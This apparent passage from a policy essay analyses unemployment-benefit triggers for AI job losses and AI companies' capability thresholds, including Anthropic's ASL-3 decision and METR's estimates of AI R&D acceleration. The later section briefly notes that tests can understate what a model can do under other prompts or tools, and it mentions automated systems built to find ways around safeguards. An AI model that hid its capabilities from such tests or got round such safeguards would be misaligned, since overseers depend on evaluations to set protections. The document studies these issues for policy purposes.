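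The Sahm rule has a similar limitation, because its indicator returns to zero after unemployment has stayed at a new high for about a year. That doesn't matter when the rule is used to start a single payment, but it would if the rule were used to set how long payments last. If AI permanently reduced the number of junior jobs, any trigger that compared the present with recent years would eventually stop registering the loss. Bills to extend benefits because of AI would need a fixed baseline or a separate condition for ending the benefits.

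### Why Extended Benefits arrive late

Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese conclude that the program has played "almost no role" in providing timely stimulus. One reason is its high thresholds. In the 2001 recession, the national insured unemployment rate peaked at 3.0 percent and the total unemployment rate at 6.3 percent, so few states qualified.

Another reason is that states normally pay half the cost. Outside 2009 to 2013, when the federal government paid the full cost, no more than 11 states had adopted the optional trigger based on total unemployment. Workers in two states with the same unemployment rate could therefore be entitled to benefits for different lengths of time. The variation is large enough that *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations* (Acosta, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) uses it to estimate the extensions' effects on the economy.

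The mandatory trigger has also become harder to reach as fewer unemployed people receive regular benefits. In 2018 only 28 percent did. Among people whose unemployment was short enough for regular benefits, the share was 63.4 percent in New Jersey and 10.8 percent in North Carolina. If those shares applied to everyone unemployed, New Jersey's insured rate would reach 5 percent when total unemployment was about 7 percent, while North Carolina's would not reach it until total unemployment was about 32 percent, higher than in the Great Depression. The real difference is smaller because more unemployed people qualify in recessions, but a state can still make the federal trigger less likely to activate by making its own benefits harder to get.

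A faster trigger would not fully remove the delay, because extended benefits go to people who have used up their regular ones. One year into a simulated recession like the one in 2008, only 0.8 percent of the labor force has been unemployed for 27 to 46 weeks. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese therefore suggest raising weekly payments by $50 when the trigger fires, which would help newly unemployed people immediately.

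Leaving the decision to Congress has not been faster. Congress has extended benefits nationally five times in 40 years, according to MIT's *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance*. The emergency programs of 1991 and 2002 began after the recessions had ended.

### Errors and gaps in the official data

State triggers rely on much smaller samples than national ones. If a state has one fiftieth of the households in the national survey, its standard error is about seven times as large, or about 0.35 points for a three-month average if monthly errors are independent. A state with a true rate of 6.0 percent would then appear to reach the 6.5 percent threshold about 7 percent of the time. The Sahm indicator for that state would also average more than 0.3 points with no change in unemployment, which is over half the 0.5 points needed to trigger it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics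 reduces these errors by combining the survey with other data in a statistical model, but it can't remove them.

Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, with Loukas Karabarbounis, used the remaining errors as a natural experiment, since some states had received longer benefits because their first published unemployment rate was wrong. An extra month of benefits changed the unemployment rate by no more than 0.04 percentage points. False alarms in this program therefore seem to cost money without doing much harm to employment, which is an argument for lowering its thresholds.

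Revisions are a smaller problem for unemployment than for most economic data. Michaillat notes that GDP figures published in January 2002 showed no clear sign of a recession, but by the end of that year revised figures showed that output had fallen in three consecutive quarters of 2001. Even without revisions, rounding can decide whether a trigger fires. The Bureau rounds its published unemployment rates to one decimal place. Using those rates, the Sahm indicator for July 2024 was 0.53, but Michaillat and Saez calculate 0.49 from the unrounded rates, which would have delayed the alarm by a month.

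A missing month is harder to deal with. The federal government shut down in October 2025, and the Bureau never carried out that month's household survey. Unemployment had been 4.4 percent in September and was first reported as 4.6 percent in November. Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* has a blank for October and 0.43 for November, the closest it had come to firing since 2024. The November value matches an average of September and November alone:

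(4.4 + 4.6) ÷ 2 − 4.07 = 0.43

Using the latest three available months instead would have included August's 4.3 percent rate and lowered the indicator to 0.37. If the Bureau had carried out the October survey and found a rate of 4.7 percent, 0.1 percentage points above November's, the indicator would have been exactly 0.50 and the rule would have fired. The indicator fell to 0.35 in December and 0.27 by February 2026, so this would probably have been another false alarm.

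Both sides would have had good reason to argue over which months to average, because $200 billion depended on the choice. A law can settle this beforehand by giving a formula for missing data and naming a backup series. Unemployment insurance claims are one candidate because states kept processing them during the shutdown, but claims miss most people who have never had a job.

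## Proposed triggers for AI job losses

Most proposals for dealing with AI job losses rely on the national unemployment rate, as recession rules do. Anthropic, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Greg Casar have each proposed a response tied to it. OpenAI has proposed automatic support but has not chosen an indicator.

| Proposal | Indicator | Threshold | Action | Switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
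| Anthropic, Tier 1 | Unemployment rate | About 5% | Investment accounts, wage insurance, training grants | No rate given |
| Anthropic, Tier 2 | Unemployment rate | About 10% | Longer benefits, relief payments, rules on the pace of displacement | As the labor market recovers, with no rate given |
| Anthropic, Tier 3 | Unemployment rate | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, possibly taxes on AI | None if the change is permanent |
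| OpenAI | "AI-driven disruption" | Not given | Cash, training, wage insurance | Not given |
| Wyden | Unemployment rate | Steps up to 8.5% | Extended benefits, with 52 weeks at 8.5% | When the rate falls back |
| Casar | Unemployment rate | Above 5% | Higher tax on AI, more public jobs | Tax rate follows unemployment, but a minimum tax remains |

### The proposals in detail

Anthropic (2026) set out its tiers in an economic policy framework published in June. It chose unemployment as the "primary trigger" because the rate is widely understood and regularly measured, and it wants governments to watch wages and labor force participation as well. The first tier describes an economy that looks normal, so its measures are meant for now. In the second tier, the government would extend unemployment benefits and make monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits and to new entrants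 who can't find a first job.

The third tier begins when unemployment exceeds "historical peaks", which could mean the US rate of 10.8 percent in 1982, 14.8 percent in April 2020 or about 25 percent in 1933. Anthropic lists taxes on AI use and a universal basic income as candidates for this tier but endorses neither. It would withdraw support after a temporary shock and make it more permanent if demand for human labor fell for good. It doesn't explain how officials would tell the two apart while unemployment was still high.

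OpenAI's April 2026 proposal is much shorter. According to the company's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, the government should first make existing programs work at scale, then define support that expands automatically when disruption from AI "exceeds defined thresholds". OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). It had received more than 400 responses by June.

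Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) in October. Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, compared with up to 26 weeks now, as Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. The bill builds on one that Wyden introduced in July 2025, and the section headings on extended benefits are identical in the two. The earlier bill, the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), gives a full schedule:

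- **13 extra weeks** when the three-month average unemployment rate, in the state or nationally, is at least 5.5 percent. The same 13 weeks are available when the Sahm rule fires on a national rise of 0.5 points.
- **26 extra weeks** at 6.5 percent, **39** at 7.5 percent and **52** at 8.5 percent.

In the 2025 bill, these weeks follow 26 weeks of regular benefits, so at 8.5 percent unemployment a person could draw 52 extra weeks, for a total of 78. The bill adds another 13 weeks when the Sahm trigger is on and unemployment is at least 5.5 percent, which could bring the total to 91. The level triggers switch off when the average falls below their thresholds. The Sahm trigger switches off only when the average has fallen for two consecutive months and is below 5.5 percent. The rate must also be less than 1.5 points above its level when the trigger fired, but this condition would rarely matter.

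Representative Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax large AI companies to pay for public jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and elder care. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Representative Casar, 2026) says each company would pay the higher of two taxes, one on its AI revenue and one on the value of the tokens it sells, which are the small units of data in which companies measure AI use. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the rates start at 2 percent on tokens and 3 percent on revenue while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and rise with unemployment. At the starting rates, a company with $10 billion in token sales and $8 billion in AI revenue would pay $240 million, because the tax on its revenue is higher than the $200 million tax on its tokens.

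None of these proposals is law. The House referred Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, to its committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means, according to U.S. House of Representatives records. Wyden's bill has three co-sponsors, all Democrats. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that he introduced it on October 23, but the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) calls it draft legislation. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

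Senator Brian Schatz reportedly wants an automatic government-wide response if unemployment exceeds 5.5 percent for two consecutive quarters, according to Stocktwits' *AI Tax Coming?*.

### A hiring slump and an ordinary recession

Two hypothetical situations, both starting from November 2026's unemployment rate of 4.0 percent, show how these triggers would behave. In the first, employers stop hiring young people because of AI, and nothing else changes. In the second, a recession unrelated to AI raises unemployment by 0.2 percentage points a month, roughly the pace of 2008 and 2009.

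People aged 20 to 24 make up about 9 percent of the labor force. If they alone were affected, about 11 percent of them (1 ÷ 0.09) would have to become unemployed to raise the national unemployment rate by 1 point. The table applies the same calculation to each threshold, using the 2025 schedule for Wyden's bill.

| Threshold | Share of workers aged 20–24 who would have to become unemployed | Month reached in the recession |
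|---|---|---|
| Wyden, rise of 0.5 points | 6% | 4 |
| Casar, above 5% | 11% | 6 |
| Wyden, 5.5% | 17% | 9 |
| Wyden, 8.5% | 50% | 24 |
| Anthropic Tier 2, about 10% | 67% | 30 |

The hiring slump would not set off any of the proposed triggers. Atkinson and Yamco estimate that the jobs missing among young workers so far would have raised national unemployment by at most 0.1 percentage points. A slump five times as large would just reach Wyden's most sensitive threshold, and only if it happened within about a year and everyone affected kept looking for work.

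Some support would still reach young people, because parts of the proposals have no trigger. The 2025 version of Wyden's bill includes a jobseeker's allowance of $250 a week, normally for up to 26 weeks, for people whom unemployment insurance doesn't cover, including new entrants to the labor force, according to the Office of Senator Bennet's summary (2025). If all of the roughly 170,000 people in a 0.1-point rise claimed the full $6,500, the cost would be about $1.1 billion. The whole program would cost much more, since self-employed people and others could claim it too.

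Casar's minimum tax would also apply during the slump. Each $100 billion of AI revenue would bring in $3 billion, enough for 50,000 public jobs if each cost $60,000 a year. Anthropic's first tier would offer young people training grants and help finding work, but its wage insurance is for people who have lost a job and taken a worse-paid one. Payments for people who can't find a first job would start only at the second tier, when unemployment is about 10 percent. A slump among young people would have to put two thirds of them out of work to reach that tier.

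In the ordinary recession, Wyden's early trigger fires in month 4. Someone laid off in month 1 would use up 26 weeks of regular benefits in about month 7, so the extension would be ready in time. With only the 5.5 percent threshold, that person would go two or three months without benefits. If a million people each drew $500 a week, 13 extra weeks would cost $6.5 billion and 52 weeks would cost $26 billion. The federal government would pay all of it instead of the usual half.

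A milder recession would not reach the later thresholds. Unemployment peaked at 6.3 percent after the 2001 recession, which would have met the thresholds in the first three rows of the table but not those for the 52 weeks or Anthropic's second tier.

Because Wyden's early trigger uses the Sahm formula, it would also have fired by mistake in the summer of 2024. The mistake would have cost far less than the $200 billion in Sahm's own proposal, since only people who had used up their regular benefits would have been paid. Attaching a sensitive trigger to a narrow benefit makes false alarms much less expensive.

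The rule for switching off is less reliable. Suppose unemployment rises to 4.8 percent and stays there. If monthly survey errors are independent, the three-month average will fall for two consecutive months about a quarter of the time by chance. The extension could then end even though unemployment had not improved. The 2025 bill limits the effect of such errors by keeping each extension on for at least 13 weeks and letting people who already have extended benefits draw what remains for up to six months.

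We can't test OpenAI's proposal against either situation because the result depends on which indicator it uses. A trigger based on youth hiring might activate in the first situation but not the second, while one based on total unemployment would activate in the second but not the first.

### Which responses depend on the cause

The recession would also raise Casar's tax in month 6, even though AI had not caused the job losses. At 10 percent unemployment, Anthropic would support government rules and incentives that "manage the pace of displacement" at individual firms. In a recession caused by a banking crisis, such rules could hold back useful technology and save few jobs.

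Extended benefits can be triggered without knowing whether AI caused the job losses, because laid-off workers need money for rent whatever caused the layoff. A limit on AI does require attributing the losses to AI, because it can prevent only the losses that AI causes.

The cost-loss rule makes the difference precise. Income support is worth paying for when the probability of serious job losses, p, exceeds C/L. A limit on AI averts the loss only if AI is the cause. If q is the probability that AI is the cause of any such losses, the limit is worthwhile when

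p × q > C/L.

Suppose a limit on AI costs $20 billion in lost output and would avert $40 billion of losses if AI were responsible for unemployment. Even once unemployment has reached 10 percent, the limit is worth imposing only if the probability that AI is the cause exceeds 50 percent. If officials think that probability is only 10 percent, the limit averts an expected $4 billion of losses at a cost of $20 billion. A higher unemployment rate is stronger evidence of job losses, but it does not by itself make AI a more likely cause.

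To support limits, Anthropic cites economic theory suggesting that governments should steer or sequence a technology's rollout when the disruption is large and they can't fully compensate the people who lose out. It also says the rules must apply to every company, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. Both points assume that AI is causing the job losses, but Anthropic's trigger doesn't test for that. To do so, the trigger would need a second condition, such as unemployment rising faster in occupations exposed to AI than in others.

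Requiring proof that AI caused the job losses would be too strict. Economists are still arguing about the payroll gap four years after ChatGPT's release, and if a limit took effect only once they agreed, the jobs could already be gone. In the example above, officials only need to think AI is more likely than not to be the cause.

A tax is harder to classify because it can serve two purposes. Casar wrote in The American Prospect that he wants his tax to slow job losses as well as fund jobs. Using a tax to slow job losses requires attributing them to AI, but a government can tax a profitable industry to pay for public jobs whatever caused the unemployment.

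But Casar's reason for taxing tokens instead of profits also depends on what causes the unemployment. In an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, he argued that AI use would grow as unemployment grew, so revenue would rise along with the need for jobs. That holds if AI is replacing workers. In an ordinary recession, companies might cut their spending on AI, and the tax would bring in less when more people needed work, unless the higher rate made up the difference. The interviewer also raised many economists' objection that taxing something businesses use in production is less efficient than taxing their profits.

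Parts of both bills may require attribution for individual workers or firms, which is harder still. Wyden's bill includes "transition wages" for people who retrain after AI displaces them. If applicants had to prove that they lost their jobs because of AI, many would struggle, because an employer who buys AI software and loses a large customer in the same month may not know which caused the layoffs. Casar's bill would tax companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download, if they use the models to reduce workforce costs. A company could avoid the tax by claiming that it was using the model to improve its service.

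OpenAI's income support proposal unnecessarily introduces the same difficulty. Its cash payments would expand only when disruption is "AI-driven", so someone would have to determine the cause before anyone was paid. OpenAI could avoid this problem by removing "AI-driven" from the condition.

The government can start paying income support before it knows why people lost their jobs, and use the following months to investigate. The cause does matter for how long support should last. If unemployment comes from a recession, benefits can end when employers start hiring again. If AI has permanently reduced the demand for labor, hiring may never recover, and it becomes hard to justify paying people in proportion to a wage they earned years ago. Anthropic would gradually move everyone towards the same basic payment.

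### Late thresholds and interested companies

The most obvious objection to Anthropic's second tier is that it comes too late. Since 1948, US unemployment has reached 10 percent only in the early 1980s, 2009 and 2020. In the recession example, unemployment takes two and a half years to reach that level. Anthropic also puts reform of the existing benefit trigger in this tier, but a better trigger is of little use if Congress starts designing it when unemployment is already 10 percent.

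In Anthropic's defence, the tiers are rough scenarios, and it wants several preparations to begin immediately. These include modernizing the computer systems for unemployment insurance, since many states took months to carry out the pandemic's emergency extensions, and creating a small government unit to flag early signals that should trigger a response. The unit could act on a hiring slump that doesn't show up in the unemployment rate, but only if it had its own indicators and thresholds. The framework currently offers nothing specific for an unemployment rate of 7 percent.

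OpenAI has not defined its thresholds, which leaves open who would set them. An anonymous critic, YLH, points out that they could be set so that the safety net never activates. The proposal commits nobody to anything until someone chooses the numbers, though it is reasonable to consult people first, and a poor number written into law could be worse than none.

The two bills give companies less opportunity to influence the indicator. Casar's tax rate would follow the Bureau of Labor Statistics' unemployment rate, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Wyden's 2025 bill has the Secretary of Labor determine the rates. It also requires the Bureau to state in every monthly jobs report whether the Sahm trigger is on, which would make it difficult for an administration to quietly ignore a threshold.

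AI companies also have an interest in how triggers are designed. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, notes that OpenAI published its ideas while facing growing competition and an upcoming stock market listing. Digital Watch warns in *AI industrial policy questions control over power, wealth and governance* that rules that leading AI firms help write may raise costs for smaller competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which takes a free-market position, objects that OpenAI's plan would entangle business with government and argues that practical reforms could manage the transition.

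Anthropic's framework is open to the same suspicion, because a company that expects to pay a tax on AI use has a reason to want a high threshold for it. The framework lists such taxes only among the possibilities for the highest tier, whereas Casar would impose one immediately. But Anthropic supports rules at the second tier that would bind its own customers, and says it is willing to pay its "fair share". Neither company told Osmonbekov whether it supports the AI taxes now before Congress.

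These interests are a reason to check the numbers but don't show that the numbers are wrong. Anyone can calculate when a 10 percent threshold would have been reached, but an indicator built from a company's private usage data is much harder to check. Anthropic itself accepts that data from one company is incomplete.

### Bills that would collect better data

A trigger that limits or taxes AI needs evidence that AI caused job losses, which the unemployment rate can't provide. GovAI reviewed six bills on AI's labor market impacts introduced in Congress between March 2025 and March 2026, including the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act and the Economy of the Future Commission Act. The bills mainly aim to improve data collection and support training. Osmonbekov describes two of the six. The AI Workforce Training Act would give companies a tax credit for training workers in AI, and the AI Workforce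 PREPARE Act would improve measurement. The table covers the PREPARE Act and two other measurement bills that Osmonbekov describes.

| Bill | Data it would supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor, and better forecasts of how automation will affect occupations | Jobs that employers never filled |
| Disclosure bill co-introduced by Representative Sara Jacobs | AI-related layoffs at large employers and federal agencies | Smaller employers and unfilled jobs |
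| Study bill from Casar and Representative Valerie Foushee | A Government Accountability Office study of jobs created, lost or changed by AI | Regular readings that could drive a trigger |

So far, the focus on layoffs fits the evidence poorly. The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring, and departures from exposed jobs have not risen. Even if employers reported every AI-related layoff, the total could stay near zero while entry-level jobs disappeared. Better occupational forecasts could help more, because they would give officials a published baseline for measuring a shortfall in hiring.

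GovAI also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. A chief executive who wants to impress investors may credit AI for cuts that would have happened anyway. If citing AI raised the company's taxes or led to limits on its use of AI, the executive would have a reason to blame weak demand instead. A law triggered by employers' explanations for layoffs would therefore change those explanations.

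Anthropic suggests collecting directly observable figures, such as how much companies use AI, and requiring AI developers and other firms to report on deployment and its effects on their workforces. Current estimates of which firms have adopted AI differ enormously, and this data would help settle the question. Officials could then compare hiring at heavy and light users without asking employers about their motives, although firms that choose to adopt AI would still differ in other ways from those that don't.

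### Stronger support without a trigger

Several organisations argue that Congress should improve support for unemployed workers now, without waiting for evidence about AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for reducing the harm of losing a job "for any reason". The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers today.

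During the pandemic, initial claims for unemployment benefits jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, according to the National Employment Law Project's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026). By then it was too late for the broad reforms that earlier commissions had recommended, so Congress added emergency programs to a system already known to be inadequate. A trigger written into law beforehand would have extended benefits sooner, but it could not have fixed the system that paid them.

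Extra weeks of benefits also do not help people who never claim them. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites a 2022 finding that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied. It also reports that claims have not risen along with unemployment in 2026. These findings suggest that the program misses many people, and they make claims a doubtful backup indicator.

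The usual objection to permanent improvements is that they cost money in good years too. If a million people a year drew the full jobseeker's allowance, it would cost $6.5 billion even if AI never caused significant unemployment. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would have the AI industry pay for stronger protections, according to a supporter quoted by the Office of Senator Kelly (2026), but this wouldn't reduce the total cost.

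The cost of unemployment insurance does stay limited, however, because payments start when a person loses a job and stop when that person finds another. If AI displaces few people, few will claim. No one has to estimate a national trend, and a noisy survey can't trigger payments to people who are still working. For basic support, unemployment insurance is better than any of the national triggers, and it would reach young people in a hiring slump if the rules covered those who have never had a job.

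National triggers make more sense for measures that would be too expensive or disruptive to keep in place all the time, such as a year of extra benefits or limits on AI. Leaving those measures to Congress in a crisis is also risky. During the slow recovery from the Great Recession, Congress let expanded benefits lapse over partisan disputes while unemployment was nearly 10 percent (Office of Senator Bennet, 2024).

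## Capability thresholds at AI companies

AI companies have written triggers for themselves, based on what their models can do. The company usually designs the test, runs it, decides whether its model has crossed the threshold, and pays for the safeguards if it has.

### From a 2024 proposal to company policies

Holden Karnofsky set out the general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays its work if they aren't ready. He helped develop the idea in 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks, and has since joined Anthropic.

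In his main example, the capability is advising a malicious amateur well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer with such a model could release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice. It would also have to protect the model's weights, the files that make up the trained model, from terrorists. A developer that couldn't do both should not release the model or even store it.

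People can accept capability thresholds even if they disagree about how close the danger is. The thresholds require safeguards when dangerous capabilities appear, and little more than testing until then. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called the approach evidence-based because no restrictions apply until a model shows the capability.

Nobody can run the real experiment, however, so most tests use an easier task, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly is unlikely to be dangerous, but a model can do well without being dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by starting safeguards when tests indicate that the capability is near.

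Transformer described three ways to enforce such commitments. Companies can make them voluntarily, governments can require companies to write and follow their own, or governments can write the commitments themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes the second approach. Large developers must publish a framework that explains their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them for breaking it. The law doesn't set the thresholds itself.

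The three leading companies have all revised their frameworks since Karnofsky described them.

| Company | Framework in 2024 | Weakened since | Strengthened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | No longer promises to pause whatever competitors do (February 2026) | Regular public risk reports, some with outside review |
| OpenAI | Release only if the risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without them, and no longer tracks persuasion (April 2025) | Written reports on whether safeguards are sufficient |
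| Google DeepMind | Thresholds, with safeguards chosen case by case | Some safeguards may depend on other developers adopting them (February 2025) | Security levels matched to thresholds, and a new threshold for manipulation (2025) |

All three frameworks now take competitors into account, so a model can cross a threshold without triggering the original safeguard. The companies reasonably argue that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful developers. But to predict what a company will do, outsiders now have to predict its rivals' behaviour too.

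Anthropic also publishes safety goals with target dates. One goal was to build an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal in October 2026, three months early. Such goals are easier to check than a promise to pause, but they commit the company to much less.

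### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which it had never applied before. The standard adds security against theft of the weights and filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, as it had for every earlier model, though it had not concluded that the model was that dangerous.

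Part of the evidence was a small human trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the general method, in which novices attempt a simulated task with and without a model and testers measure how much the model helps. In Anthropic's trial, eight to ten people per group spent up to two days writing a plan, which outside experts graded. The average score was 25 percent for people with only the internet and 63 percent for people with Opus 4, each give or take 13 points.

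Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of about 2.5. Anthropic's system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, treated a factor of up to 2.8 as acceptable and 5 or more as a significant extra risk, so a rule based on the estimate alone would not have been triggered.

But the estimate was very imprecise. If the 13-point margins are 95 percent confidence intervals, the true factor could be from about 1.4 to 4.4. If they are standard deviations of individual scores, the range is about 1.8 to 3.6. Both ranges include 2.8. To exclude 2.8 when the true factor is 2.5, Anthropic would have needed at least 100 people in each group. Writing a plan is also much easier than carrying it out, so even a precise estimate would have left the real danger uncertain.

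OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. Its threshold for a "High" rating was that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model met this threshold, but it applied the rating and the matching safeguards as a precaution.

Anthropic had already committed in its policy to treat a model as over the threshold if the company couldn't show otherwise. OpenAI presented its caution as a choice, so it is harder to know whether the company would be as cautious if the safeguards were more expensive.

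### How "cannot rule out" reverses the burden of proof

A company can wait to take precautions until tests show that a model is dangerous, or it can take precautions until tests show that the model is safe. The two rules would lead to the same decision if the test were perfect, but with a noisy test, the first can leave a dangerous model without precautions and the second can impose them on a safe model.

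Suppose a dangerous model is one unit above the threshold and a harmless one is one unit below it. Both rules require 95 percent confidence in a one-sided test. The precise test has a standard error of half a unit, and the weak test has a standard error of one unit.

| Rule | Test | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act once danger is shown | Precise | 36% | Under 0.1% |
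| Act once danger is shown | Weak | 74% | 0.4% |
| Act until danger is ruled out | Precise | Under 0.1% | 36% |
| Act until danger is ruled out | Weak | 0.4% | 74% |

A developer with a poor test can usually avoid adding safeguards under the first rule, but usually has to add safeguards it may not need under the second. The second rule therefore gives it a reason to build a better test.

An AI company has a reason to choose tests that its model will fail, or to put little effort into running them. A model that looks harmless may do much better with different prompts, further training or access to tools. Karnofsky therefore wants experienced testers to try to get the best possible performance out of a model. Tests can also overstate a model's abilities, since it can pass by memorising similar problems.

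Under the cost-loss rule, "cannot rule out" is the right standard when a response costs little relative to the loss it would avert. Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguards cost $50 million and would avert a $10 billion loss if the model were dangerous. They are worth having if the probability of danger exceeds 0.5 percent, so a model with a 5 percent chance of being dangerous should have them. A pause that costs $5 billion and averts the same loss is worth it only if the probability exceeds 50 percent. A company that uses the same standard of proof for both will either apply safeguards too late or pause too readily.

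### Costs, and thresholds that move

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Constitutional Classifiers*, safety filters of this kind added about 24 percent to the cost of running a model and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. Biologists with legitimate questions may be refused more often than the average user.

A false alarm under this standard also tends to be permanent, because the next model is usually more capable and at least as hard to clear. Anthropic can remove the safeguards only if its tests improve faster than its models.

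Another objection is that companies reinterpret thresholds that are about to apply. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with unusual access or skill. The change may have been sensible, since stopping such people is very hard. But a standard constrains a company only weakly if the company can narrow it a week before it takes effect.

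Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research raises the same concern. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a recent change to it. Under the July 2026 policy, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
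2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI doing the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

The March 2025 version compared progress with the average pace from 2018 to early 2024. Both versions require the pace to double, but a company can usually double its average pace sooner than its fastest pace.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent months investigating this at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The threshold of 2 is in the middle of that interval, so a company that required proof of a doubling would not act, while one that had to act unless it could rule out a doubling would. Anthropic's definition is closer to the second standard because it requires only that the company expects the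 doubling and that AI is a plausible cause.

Even so, Anthropic and its reviewers disagreed about when the threshold was crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed it, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet it. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first concerns the company's direction and the second concerns a single model. A policy that requires safeguards for particular models needs to specify which of these counts.

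The second condition, attribution, is as disputed here as it is for jobs. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra computing power that Anthropic probably gave its researchers for experiments.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. That doubling coincided with reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems. Anthropic may simply have had the same improvement a year later.

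The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted the public chart with a one-time jump followed by faster growth and estimated a speed-up of 1.63 times rather than 2.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. That is a legitimate worry, but without that evidence, outsiders can't check the assessment's conclusions and have to rely on the judgment of METR and the company.

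### Models that outgrow their tests

METR's best-known indicator is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that model capabilities are becoming harder to measure. They report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

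These figures can be very uncertain. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do almost all the tasks in the test, and few were long enough to show where it would fail.

That interval covers more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the November rate. If a policy set a threshold on the time horizon and the interval stayed equally wide as models improved, a "cannot rule out" rule would trigger when the upper limit reached the threshold, about nine months before the central estimate did. A rule requiring proof would trigger when the lower limit reached it, about four months after the central estimate. The standard of proof would then matter more than most arguments about where to put the threshold.

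The interval also leaves out some of the error. METR treats the time people need for each task as known, although it often comes from a few attempts or an estimate. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the intervals widened by 14 percent. A systematic error as large as the variation between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A trigger based on the rate of progress would therefore be more reliable than one based on a number of hours, though measuring the rate would require data from several models.

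Task length is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

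Longer tests would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. A company that spends billions on computing can afford this, but the new tests may become too easy for models within a year.

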